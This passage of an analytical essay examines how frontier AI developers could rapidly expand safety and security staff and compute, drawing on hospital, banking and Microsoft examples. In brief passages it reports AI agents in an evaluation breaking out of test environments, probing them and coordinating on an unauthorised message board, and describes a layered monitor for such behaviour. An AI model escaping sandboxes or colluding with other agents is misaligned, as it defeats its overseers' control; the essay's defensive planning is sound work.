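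This kind of trigger can fire before any harm occurs, and it shows which team needs help. It is also easy to distort, because reviewers under pressure can lower the ratio by dismissing flags. Reviewers at Anthropic had wrongly dismissed some flags. The invented firm would need to have a second person recheck a sample of dismissals each week, and to count the wrongly dismissed flags as unresolved.

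A ratio also leaves out work that nobody has scheduled. Anthropic reviewed only samples of its evaluation transcripts, and the rest never entered a queue, so they could not add to a backlog however many there were.

Dates are the simplest trigger and the least sensitive to danger. A company could start a surge a month before each large training run, or every January. The surge would take people from other work even when there was little danger, and might come too late when there was a lot. A date tied to a project will also move if the project is rescheduled, as the start of Anthropic's pretraining moved from November to January.

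Fixed dates are better triggers for inspections than for surges. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals. A monthly search of evaluation logs would have found Anthropic's January incident within about a month, provided it covered the right transcripts. The July search shows that covering the right ones is hard.

### How sure to be before activating

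None of these triggers gives certainty, so the company needs to decide how likely a danger must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of the surge, L the loss if the danger is real and the company does nothing, and r the share of that loss that a surge would prevent. The company pays C whether or not the danger is real. In return it avoids a loss of rL with probability p, which is worth prL on average. The surge is worth its cost when prL is greater than C, which gives the rule

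p > C/(rL).

Suppose the surge costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of a 50-unit loss. The company should then activate the plan once the probability that the danger is real reaches 1/(0.2 × 50), or 10 per cent, even though nine in ten activations at that threshold would be false alarms.

The threshold depends heavily on r, the share of the loss a surge prevents, and L, the size of the loss, and both are guesses. If a surge prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If the loss is 500 units instead of 50, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A company that counts only its own losses will also choose a higher threshold than the public would want. If half of the 50 units falls on outsiders, the company's threshold rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

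Waiting for better evidence usually lowers r in the same formula, because a later surge prevents less of the loss, and a lower r raises the required probability. If the company waits too long, it may be right not to surge at all, even though surging earlier would have been right.

The rule also applies to each stage separately. The figures below are invented. They assume that a small first stage can prevent half of what the whole surge would, because it takes the quickest measures, such as revoking access and blocking outbound traffic.

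| Decision | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Activate when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surge at once | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Stage 1 alone | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| Stage 2, once stage 1 is under way | 0.9 | A further 10% | 18% |

On these figures, the company should start stage 1 on quite weak evidence, but wait to start stage 2 until the evidence is stronger than it would have needed to launch the whole surge at once.

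### False alarms

A trigger based on weak evidence will produce false alarms. Suppose the company checks its trigger once a week and two real events occur each year, in separate weeks. If the trigger detects 90 per cent of real events, it produces 1.8 true alarms a year on average. If it also has a 5 per cent chance of going off by mistake in each of the other 50 weeks, it produces 2.5 false alarms a year on average. More than half of the alarms are then false, despite the seemingly low error rate.

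About 42 per cent of the alarms are real, which is still well above the 10 per cent threshold. Under the formula, the company would therefore launch the whole surge after every alarm, or about four times a year. The formula's weakness is that it considers each surge separately. If a surge lasts three months, four of them fill the year and the company never returns to normal operations. Staff who have interrupted their work for two false alarms are also likely to respond more slowly to the next alarm.

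A cheap first stage reduces this problem by giving the company time to check whether each alarm is real. Launching the whole surge after all 4.3 alarms costs 4.3 units a year. Starting stage 1 after each alarm and adding stage 2 only for the 1.8 that prove real costs about 2 units a year, with 0.43 for stage 1 and 1.62 for stage 2.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because checking delays stage 2. On the figures above, the staged approach is better only if the delayed surge can still prevent at least 17.5 per cent of the loss, compared with 20 per cent without the delay. A first stage that only investigates could easily push the surge below that threshold, so the first stage also has to start closing access and moving people while the investigation runs.

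The case for a small first stage is much stronger if real events are rare. If one happens every five years, the same trigger gives 0.18 true alarms a year and about 2.6 false ones, so between 6 and 7 per cent of alarms are real. That is below the 10 per cent needed to justify the whole surge but well above the 2 per cent needed for stage 1.

Anthropic used a similar two-step method when it widened its search after finding the January break-in. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. No human team could have read them all. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, or one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Finding known cases again is a fairly weak test of the method, because it gives little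 evidence of whether the method would catch incidents that look different from those four.

### Perplexity as a shared threshold

Each trigger so far applies to only one company. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measurement that could be used to set limits for all of them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen in training. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

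OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. The third column of the table converts Pachocki's other figures in the same way.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability Pachocki associates with it |
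|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last of these ranges, but he does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing them. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

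The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the chief scientist gave neither an initial value for the limit nor a date when it might take effect, although Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

OpenAI lists four weaknesses in the measurement:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
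- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

The omission of later training is probably the most serious of these for a trigger. The published chart in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in that period, so a perplexity trigger would have missed one of the largest recent gains in capability. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The test data are OpenAI's internal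 code, and the company concedes that the sample is small.

Comparison between companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data with permission. The two companies' models also divide text into tokens in the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other developers might need to measure prediction per byte of text instead, because they use different tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. That would matter more for ranking products than for warning that something new may be coming.

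Perplexity is attractive as a trigger for a surge plan mainly because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before it has taught the model to carry out tasks and before most capability tests mean much. The invented firm could activate stage 1 when the perplexity of a model in training falls below its predecessor's by a set amount on the same test data, without waiting for a common standard. It would have to shrink that amount with each generation, because perplexity has an unknown floor, and keep a separate capability threshold for gains from later training.

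### A formula from banking

Bank regulators have used a trigger with a published number for more than a decade. The countercyclical capital buffer makes banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, so that they can absorb losses later. In its 2010 guidance the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, based the buffer on the ratio of a country's private credit to its GDP. Regulators calculate the gap, in percentage points, between this ratio and its long-term trend. The guide for the buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, is

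- 0 if the gap is below 2 points
- 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8 if the gap is between 2 and 10 points
- 2.5 if the gap is above 10 points.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent.

The committee told regulators to use the formula as a starting point and to apply judgement, and they did. Britain's gap was well below zero in the late 2010s, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England set a 1 per cent buffer anyway, from November 2018, and cut it to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The formula would have been a poor guide to that cut, because a recession reduces GDP, which raises the ratio just when banks need permission to use the capital they have saved.

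Regulators openly departed from the formula, and anyone could calculate what it would have required. A frontier AI developer could give its executives the same freedom by publishing a number, letting them override it, and requiring them to explain each override. Pachocki's proposal includes a candidate measurement but no number, so nobody could yet identify a departure from it.

Under the banking rule, regulators also normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer, but they can cut it with immediate effect. A bank therefore builds its reserve in good times and draws on it in a crisis. A surge plan lets a company keep fewer specialists in normal times, but the company must then find the rest when it has the least time.

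### Named scenarios or general capabilities

A trigger usually reflects a prediction about what will happen next. A company that expects someone to try to steal its model weights will watch for intruders and train people to stop them. If the danger takes another form, both the trigger and the training may be of little use.

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They propose asking which abilities would help in many different crises, rather than planning for a particular one. They write for governments, but a developer faces much the same choice.

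Their method starts with four kinds of threat: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they collect eight scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether someone causes the harm on purpose. They then rate each government ability against each scenario on whether the ability applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might cause.

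In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, changing the rule for setting priorities made little difference. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system rose to 32 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

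This suggests that a developer should keep the triggers specific and the first stage of the response general. Staff need to know exactly which observation activates the plan. Responders should be able to revoke access, search logs, isolate a computing cluster and withdraw a model, because those skills are useful against a thief, a dishonest employee or an escaped agent.

Such a team would still need specialists for some crises. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated abilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any of those 12 could not respond adequately.

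## Expanding the teams in stages

Once someone activates a surge plan, the company needs people who can start within days. It can reassign its own staff, call in contractors or reservists (outsiders who have agreed beforehand to come when needed), or hire. The table gives rough estimates for a company like the invented firm.

| Source | Time until they are useful | What they can safely do at first |
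|---|---|---|
| Reassigned staff who used to do this work | Days | Most of their old job |
| Other reassigned staff | One to six weeks | Repair systems they built, sort alerts, run tests from written instructions |
| Outsiders the company has already vetted | Days to two weeks | Attack isolated copies of systems, analyse logs, advise |
| Outsiders it has not vetted | One to three months | The same work, later |
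| New hires | Three to six months | Take over work that turns out to be permanent |

Hiring is too slow for the surge itself. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how the US government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. The full report found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A company can move faster, but it still has to vet recruits and wait for them to leave their old jobs. New hires matter mainly because they let reassigned staff return to their usual work.

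Outsiders also come too late if the company starts looking for them after the crisis has begun. In the spring of 2020, a community hospital in Yonkers, New York, hired 41 travel nurses to support its 47 emergency nurses and 29 intensive-care nurses. *Community Hospital Response to COVID-19 Outbreak* (Abdul Rahman, Guidry and colleagues, 2022) reports that licensing and credential checks kept the first of them off the wards until 9 April, five days after the hospital's daily count of confirmed cases had peaked. The emergency department was short of staff during the surge and overstaffed afterwards. Until the travel nurses arrived, the hospital moved its own nurses with intensive-care experience back from other departments and gave the rest short courses on ventilators and critical-care drugs.

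Reassigned staff arrive soonest, but they also create a security risk. Each of them needs access to unfamiliar systems, and an intruder could steal their new accounts. Anthropic spent part of its spring 2026 drive reducing the number of people with standing access to sensitive systems, and adding staff carelessly would reverse that. The invented firm should grant access for one task at a time, let it expire automatically, and give newcomers no access to the model weights.

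### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who already work on it, and those people get less done while they teach. Each extra person also means more coordination. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", but a surge plan still has to calculate whether newcomers will get more done than the specialists could have done in the time spent helping them.

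If N newcomers each do a fraction w of a specialist's work and each take up a fraction m of a specialist's time for mentoring, the net gain is equivalent to N(w − m) full-time specialists.

Suppose the hypothetical firm moves 150 people into safety and security at once, about as many as Anthropic moved in the spring. At first, each person does 0.3 of a specialist's work but takes up 0.2 of a specialist's time, for a net gain of only 15 specialists' work. Six weeks later, each does 0.7 of a specialist's work and takes up 0.05 of a specialist's time, which raises the net gain to 97.5 specialists' work.

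If the firm moved 600 people instead, it would have to include many whose skills are further from the work, and mentoring each of them might take 40% of a specialist's time. The first weeks would then bring a net loss.

| People added | Output of each (w) | Mentoring for each (m) | Net gain | Specialists occupied with mentoring, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, first weeks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15 | 30 |
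| 150, six weeks later | 0.7 | 0.05 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| 600, first weeks | 0.3 | 0.4 | −60 | 240 |

The loss would be temporary if the 600 learned as quickly as the 150. After six weeks they would be adding the equivalent of 390 specialists, and they would make up the lost work within another week. But an intruder can do most of the damage in those six weeks, and 600 people probably would not learn that quickly when training them already took nearly all of their mentors' time.

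Moving people in stages avoids some of this problem, because the first group can help teach the next. If the firm adds 150 people and then another 150 six weeks later, the second group needs 30 full-time mentors when the first group is already doing the work of 97.5 people. The firm's plan puts the stages closer together, moving 100 people in the first week and 200 more within a month. On the same figures, it would occupy up to 60 mentors at once, a fifth of the specialists. The firm could spare that many, but the first 100 people would still be learning when the next 200 arrived.

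Whether new staff help also depends on how long the surge lasts. *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (The Shape of Code, 2014) derives the condition for a newcomer to make up for the specialist time spent on their training before a deadline. If training uses an amount E of specialist time, and the newcomer contributes nothing during training but adds an amount e of work per day afterward, they help only if more than E/e days remain after training.

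For example, if training takes two weeks and uses ten specialist-days, and the newcomer then adds half a day's work per day, the company breaks even after 20 more working days, or six weeks in all. In a shorter surge, the newcomer would be a net loss, so the company would do better to call only on people who already know the systems. The post's author found no data on how much effort training takes in software projects. A company would have to measure it in drills, and until then any figures in its plan, like those for the invented firm, are guesses.

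### When extra people do help

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, argued that Brooks's law applies only near the end of a project and that managers are bad at recognising the end. A team that believes it is three weeks from finishing may be six months away, which leaves plenty of time for newcomers to contribute more work than their training takes up. He also thought Brooks had exaggerated the training time. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months before two more join, and each newcomer needs a month to learn what the others have done. McConnell called that absurd, since three people could hardly have produced a month's worth of material to learn in two months.

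His point about timing applies well to security. The spring drive at Anthropic ran from April to early summer, long enough for most engineers to become useful. His point about training is less applicable. The Shape of Code's author told a reader that newcomers mainly need to learn the assumptions and aims behind the code, and that this knowledge is scattered among the team. A newcomer to an AI developer's security team can read the firewall rules in an afternoon but may need weeks to learn which strange traffic is normal.

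Evidence from actual projects is mixed. QSM, a company that sells software-estimation tools, compared projects with large teams against the average in its database. The large teams did not take notably longer, but their software had more defects, and they cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines of code and almost eight times the average for one of a million lines. The comparison did not test the effect of adding people late, and companies may have given their hardest projects to the largest teams. But if larger teams do cause more defects, that should worry anyone planning a security surge more than delay would, because a defect in an access control can let an intruder in.

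How much extra people help depends mostly on whether the company can divide the work. A hundred engineers can replace old passwords in a hundred separate systems with little discussion, but they cannot all redesign the system that controls access to the weights, because each change affects the others. The plan should therefore list tasks that newcomers can do separately, with written instructions, and reserve the design work for specialists. Another way to limit the burden, described in a comment on The Shape of Code's post, is to send all the newcomers' questions to one experienced person so that everyone else can keep working. At the invented firm, one mentor for every ten newcomers would cut the mentoring per newcomer from 0.2 to 0.1 and raise the initial gain from 15 to 30.

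### How hospitals stretch their specialists

Hospitals have more experience than software firms in pairing a few specialists with many helpers. *Nursing Surge Capacity Strategies for Management of Critically Ill Adults with COVID-19* gives a standard ratio of one intensive-care nurse to two patients. For a surge, it recommends teams of one intensive-care nurse and two reassigned nurses for every four patients. This raises the number of nurses per patient but doubles the number of patients each specialist is responsible for.

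At this ratio, each reassigned nurse could receive at most 0.5 of the intensive-care nurse's time, even if she did nothing but supervise. *Surge Capacity and Capability* (Kearns, Cairns and Cairns, 2014) cites a burns programme in Israel that used short training, given at the moment of need, to reach about ten other nurses for each trained burns nurse, which leaves at most 0.1 of the burns nurse's time for each. The invented firm's figures of 0.2 and 0.4 lie between these two limits, but that makes them plausible at best, since nursing skills are more standardised than knowledge of one company's network.

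Hospitals also matched nurses' work to their experience. At two hospitals described in *Challenges of Redeployment to ICU*, nurses who had once worked in intensive care returned as full members of staff. Nurses without that experience fetched equipment, checked colleagues' protective clothing and helped to turn patients, and managers tried to assign them less critically ill patients. They typically served two or three stints of four to six weeks. Qatif Central Hospital in Saudi Arabia expanded from 20 intensive-care beds to 50 with 70 nurses. According to *A Nursing Care Model for Surge Capacity Management in Intensive Care Units*, 20 of them were intensive-care nurses acting as instructors, 30 had worked in other kinds of critical care, and only 20 had taken a rapid course.

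An AI developer could copy the Saudi proportions by keeping a list of everyone on its staff who has worked in safety or security before, and calling on them first. They would need little mentoring and could teach others. A company that starts with whichever engineers are free will get more people who need the most help.

### Deciding in advance how far quality may fall

Any large surge brings in less experienced people, so quality is likely to suffer. Hospital planners plan for this by defining three levels of surge according to the standard of care patients can expect. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* calls these conventional, contingency and crisis care. In conventional care, a hospital's spaces, staff and supplies match its daily practice. In contingency care they do not, but patients notice little difference. In crisis care, the hospital cannot meet its usual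 standard and gives the best care the circumstances allow.

The table's hospital examples come from Kearns and colleagues. The entries for the invented firm apply the same idea to safety and security.

| Level | In a hospital | At the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Staff stay on after their shifts; some patients wait in beds in the hall; all get normal care | Specialists put off their own projects; every check runs in full |
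| Contingency | Conference rooms become wards; dermatologists and nurse administrators treat patients; staff substitute some drugs | Newcomers sort alerts and make routine repairs; a specialist approves each change; ordinary requests for access wait a week |
| Crisis | Staff work in tents with any willing helper and decide who gets a ventilator | Specialists check only a sample of repairs; the firm disconnects systems it has no time to inspect |

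The levels measure quality and the stages of a surge measure size, and neither determines the other. With good instructions and enough mentors, the invented firm might complete both stages without going beyond the contingency level. A firm with neither could reach the crisis level after adding 50 people.

If the levels are written down, staff who skip a check will know whether they are following the plan or making a mistake, and executives will know what they are accepting when they approve the next level. Kearns and colleagues recommend involving whoever reviews ethical policy during planning, so that everyone understands how much latitude they may need. They also want hospitals to leave the crisis level as soon as they reasonably can.

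A hospital may have no alternative to worse care in a crisis, because it cannot stop patients from arriving. An AI developer, though, creates much of its own workload and can reduce it by postponing a training run, a product or a release. It therefore has no good reason to test a new model to a crisis standard and then release it on time. The invented firm's plan should allow lower standards only for work that cannot wait, such as expelling an intruder, and should forbid any release that depends on checks done at the crisis level.

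### Microsoft's 2002 security push

The best-documented surge in the software industry began after Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft employees in January 2002 to make security the company's priority. Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* that Microsoft told 8,500 software engineers to stop writing new code and review Windows' existing code.

Microsoft had previously asked two or three specialists to review all of Windows and report the flaws. Steve Lipner, who ran that group, later called this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In 2002 his specialists taught the staff instead. According to CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, about four people trained all 8,500 staff in the last week of January, filling a room of about 950 seats ten times. Program managers, developers and testers had separate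 courses. On 1 February everyone stopped other work and began listing the ways an attacker might get in, reviewing code, and testing attacks.

Four teachers for 8,500 people is far below any mentoring figure in the invented example. It was possible because the engineers were examining Windows, which they already knew, and only had to learn what a security flaw looks like. An AI developer gets the same advantage when it asks engineers to secure the systems they built, as Anthropic did when the people who made its training environments repaired them.

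Microsoft planned to spend one month on the review and took nearly two. Gates said the company's security effort cost more than $100 million over six months, mostly from the break in development. Microsoft also delayed its next server system and a test version of its database, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. A company that agrees to a one-month freeze should probably decide beforehand what happens if the work takes twice as long.

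The results look good, but it is hard to tell what caused them. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reported 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, the first server version to go through the new process. Microsoft's bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. Michael Howard, one of the specialists who had taught the courses, avoided firm conclusions. Microsoft had also changed its development methods, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the two-month review. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) pointed out that the review came late, two years into the development of Windows Server 2003, when engineers could inspect old decisions but not easily undo them.

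Microsoft made the security push a regular step in its process. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) explain that each product goes through a push late in development, when the code is nearly complete. They say this timing began as a historical accident, but they came to prefer it because reviewers see the finished version, including old code that nobody has changed. A central security team gives each product team an adviser and independently reviews the product before release. Lipner and Howard consider such a team critical and prefer to build it in-house because its members need frequent contact with developers and access to sensitive information, though consultants may help build and train it.

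### Later expansions at Microsoft and Facebook

Microsoft had more than 8,500 security experts by 2022, according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). That was about as many people as it had diverted for the push 20 years earlier. The following year, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board recommended that the company consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements.

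Microsoft enlarged the initiative the next month and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. In its September 2024 progress report, the company put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers and listed work such as removing 730,000 unused applications. In April 2025, almost a year and a half into the initiative, it reported that it had nearly completed 5 of its 28 objectives and made significant progress on another 11, which left 12 further behind.

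These are Microsoft's own figures, and a full-time equivalent may combine many people who each spend a few hours a week on security. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not check them, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, which those organisations ran on their own servers. The breaches suggest that repairing years of neglect takes longer than a surge should last, although they do not show that the initiative failed, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. If exit criteria depend on completing such repairs, staff may never return to their former work.

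Facebook expanded its safety and security workforce mainly by hiring and contracting. In October 2017, after disclosures about Russian influence on its platform, it promised to increase that workforce from 10,000 people to 20,000 by the end of 2018. Mark Zuckerberg warned investors that the spending would reduce profits. By the end of 2018 the company counted more than 30,000 people. About half of them reviewed content, and many of these reviewers worked for outside firms.

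Facebook could expand that quickly because content review is easy to divide among people who each judge one post at a time against written rules. The same growth did much less for technical security. In September 2018 Facebook disclosed that attackers had exploited a flaw in its code, dating from July 2017, to take over what turned out to be about 30 million accounts. Additional content reviewers could not have found the flaw. The expansion also harmed some moderators, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to those who said the work had damaged their mental health.

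Facebook's total of 30,000 is therefore a poor measure of what it had gained. A surge plan to add "300 more people for safety and security" has the same weakness unless it specifies how many will do each type of work. At the invented firm, adding 300 people to label suspicious requests would not make its networks any more secure.

### Reserves and standby contracts

O'Brien and colleagues propose ways for a government to have outside specialists ready before a crisis. The most ambitious is a national reserve corps. Its members would work for companies, universities and research groups in normal times, already hold security clearances, and train together, perhaps twice a year. The report recommends a status that would let them serve up to 130 days a year. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge if their members have never worked together.

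The other arrangements use contracts. Under a "zero-hour" contract, specialists receive clearance and badges in advance, remain available, and bill only for the hours they work. A framework contract sets terms with several suppliers beforehand, so an agency can order work when it needs it. According to interviews for the Institute for Law & AI and its partners, such an order takes a few weeks, or at most one to two months. An agency can also include a clause in its ordinary contracts that lets it reassign people already working for it to a crisis.

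An AI developer could copy all three types of contract. The redirection clause is the cheapest, because the contractors already know the company. Zero-hour contracts suit the hypothetical firm's first stage, which has to move 100 people within a week. A framework contract might be too slow even for the second stage, which allows a month.

Contractors still need supervision. US agencies must keep enough expertise to judge a contractor's work and consider alternatives, and they may not let contractors direct government staff. A company has reason to adopt similar rules, because executives who cannot evaluate outside advice during an emergency will have to follow it. Anthropic's break-ins from a contractor's test environment show that problems can also start with contractors.

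A standby contract is least reliable when several clients call at once. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had reason to want the same kind of investigator. O'Brien and colleagues expect employers to resist lending experts in a crisis that makes those experts more valuable to the employers themselves. A company should therefore ask a supplier how many other developers it has promised the same people to, and pay for priority if there is more than one. AI developers are also unlikely to lend each other staff, because they would need those people themselves and because the staff would see a competitor's secrets.

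A company could instead create a reserve among its own employees. Spanish hospitals drew on an unplanned reserve of this kind during the pandemic. According to *All for One and One for All*, they increased intensive-care beds by an average of 160 per cent, and the specialists they added included former trainees, doctors who had previously covered night calls, and retired colleagues. Most of these specialists would already have known the unit's routines.

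At the invented firm, 100 product engineers could each spend one week a quarter with a security team. That would take 400 working weeks a year, roughly the time of eight or nine full-time employees. Suppose this practice let each engineer start a surge doing 0.7 of a specialist's work and needing 0.05 of a specialist's time for mentoring, instead of 0.3 and 0.2. Stage 1 would then add the equivalent of 65 specialists in its first week rather than 10. The real benefit would be smaller, because people forget and systems change between visits, but even half of it would be large for the staff time involved.

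### Whether a surge can replace standing teams

The ability to assemble 300 people in a month is a weak reason for a company to employ fewer specialists in normal times. Suppose the invented firm cut its standing staff from 300 to 100 and planned to make up the difference with newcomers. To match the 315 full-time equivalents that the original firm has at the start of a surge of 150 people, it would need another 215. At a net gain of 0.1 each, that would take 2,150 newcomers, who would need 430 mentors, and the firm would have only 100.

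A smaller group could eventually close the gap. With 331 newcomers, the reduced firm would reach 315 after six weeks, when each newcomer contributes a net 0.65. But in the first weeks it would have only about 133, less than half of what the original firm had, and about two-thirds of its specialists would be busy mentoring.

Standing teams also do work that must be done before a surge. They run the tests and monitors that trigger it, maintain the instructions that newcomers follow, and know which past repairs were temporary. Kearns and colleagues describe how hospitals' interest in surge capacity faded whenever a war ended or a pandemic subsided. A plan with no permanent staff responsible for it would probably become outdated in the same way.

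On 18 August 2026 OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, part of this standing capacity. A spokesperson told TNW, which updated its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

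The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still existed. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and apparently nobody lost their job. OpenAI was also still applying its preparedness thresholds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the denial, reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might meet the highest threshold for cybersecurity.

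There is a reasonable case for distributing the work, because specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a design before it is finished, while a separate team may write warnings that nobody acts on. But distributing it makes staff harder to allocate in a surge. Someone has to decide whether the next 50 people should go to biological testing or network monitoring, and each field's leader will see the need in their own field. Jain could decide if she had the authority and a current view of all the teams. OpenAI has not described how it would make that choice in an emergency.

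The episode does not show OpenAI replacing standing capacity with a surge, because the engineers it moved to security in August could not have done the preparedness team's work. Current headcounts are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, but gave no figure for each. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that another group OpenAI broke up in 2026 had seven people, but their task was to promote the company's stated mission, so the number is of little use in estimating how many people test or protect OpenAI's models.

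A surge plan could prevent this uncertainty by setting a minimum for standing staff. The invented firm's two stages bring in 300 newcomers. If each takes 0.2 to 0.4 of a mentor's time, they need the equivalent of 60 to 120 full-time mentors. If specialists should spend no more than half their time on mentoring, the firm needs between 120 and 240 of them. Its 300 specialists would be enough if any of them could mentor any newcomer, but they are split between safety and security. If only 100 work in security and all the newcomers go there, mentoring would take 60 per cent of those specialists' time even at 0.2 per newcomer. The minimum therefore has to apply separately to each kind of work, and the firm would have to send some of the newcomers elsewhere, train a reserve in advance, or hire more security specialists before it needs them.

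## Expanding compute for safety and security

Compute is easier to reassign than people. A chip that trained a model in the morning can run safety tests in the afternoon, while people new to safety work need mentoring. But extra chips help only if someone has already written the tests and staff have time to deal with the results.

### What the compute pays for

The more work AI agents do, the more activity there is to monitor. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

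Testing takes a lot of compute because testers want to know the most a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company let some agents in the evaluation behind the July breach reason at far greater length than its products allow. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their test environment and join the unauthorised message board they used to coordinate. A company that uses more compute for testing therefore has to set aside more for monitoring the tests.

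Alignment researchers use compute to train and retrain models while they look for ways to correct bad behavior. Security teams run models over the company's own code and networks to find flaws before an attacker does.

The most sensitive models also need their own computing clusters, cut off from the internet and from other internal systems. Such a cluster may need few additional chips, but the company cannot easily lend idle chips to other teams. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the loss, and it had put little effort into corresponding physical security.

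### How compute moves

On a large cluster, software called a scheduler decides which job runs on which chips. The quickest way to move compute to safety work is to give safety jobs a higher priority. The scheduler then interrupts lower-priority jobs, which later resume from their last checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far.

A company can also reserve a share of its cluster for safety teams. Other teams may borrow idle reserved chips but lose them as soon as a safety job arrives. This suits monitoring jobs, which cannot wait in a queue while the model they monitor is running.

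Stopping a training run frees the largest block of compute at once. If the hypothetical firm saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping a run that uses 20 units loses at most 20 unit-hours of work, which is a much smaller loss than the delay to the model.

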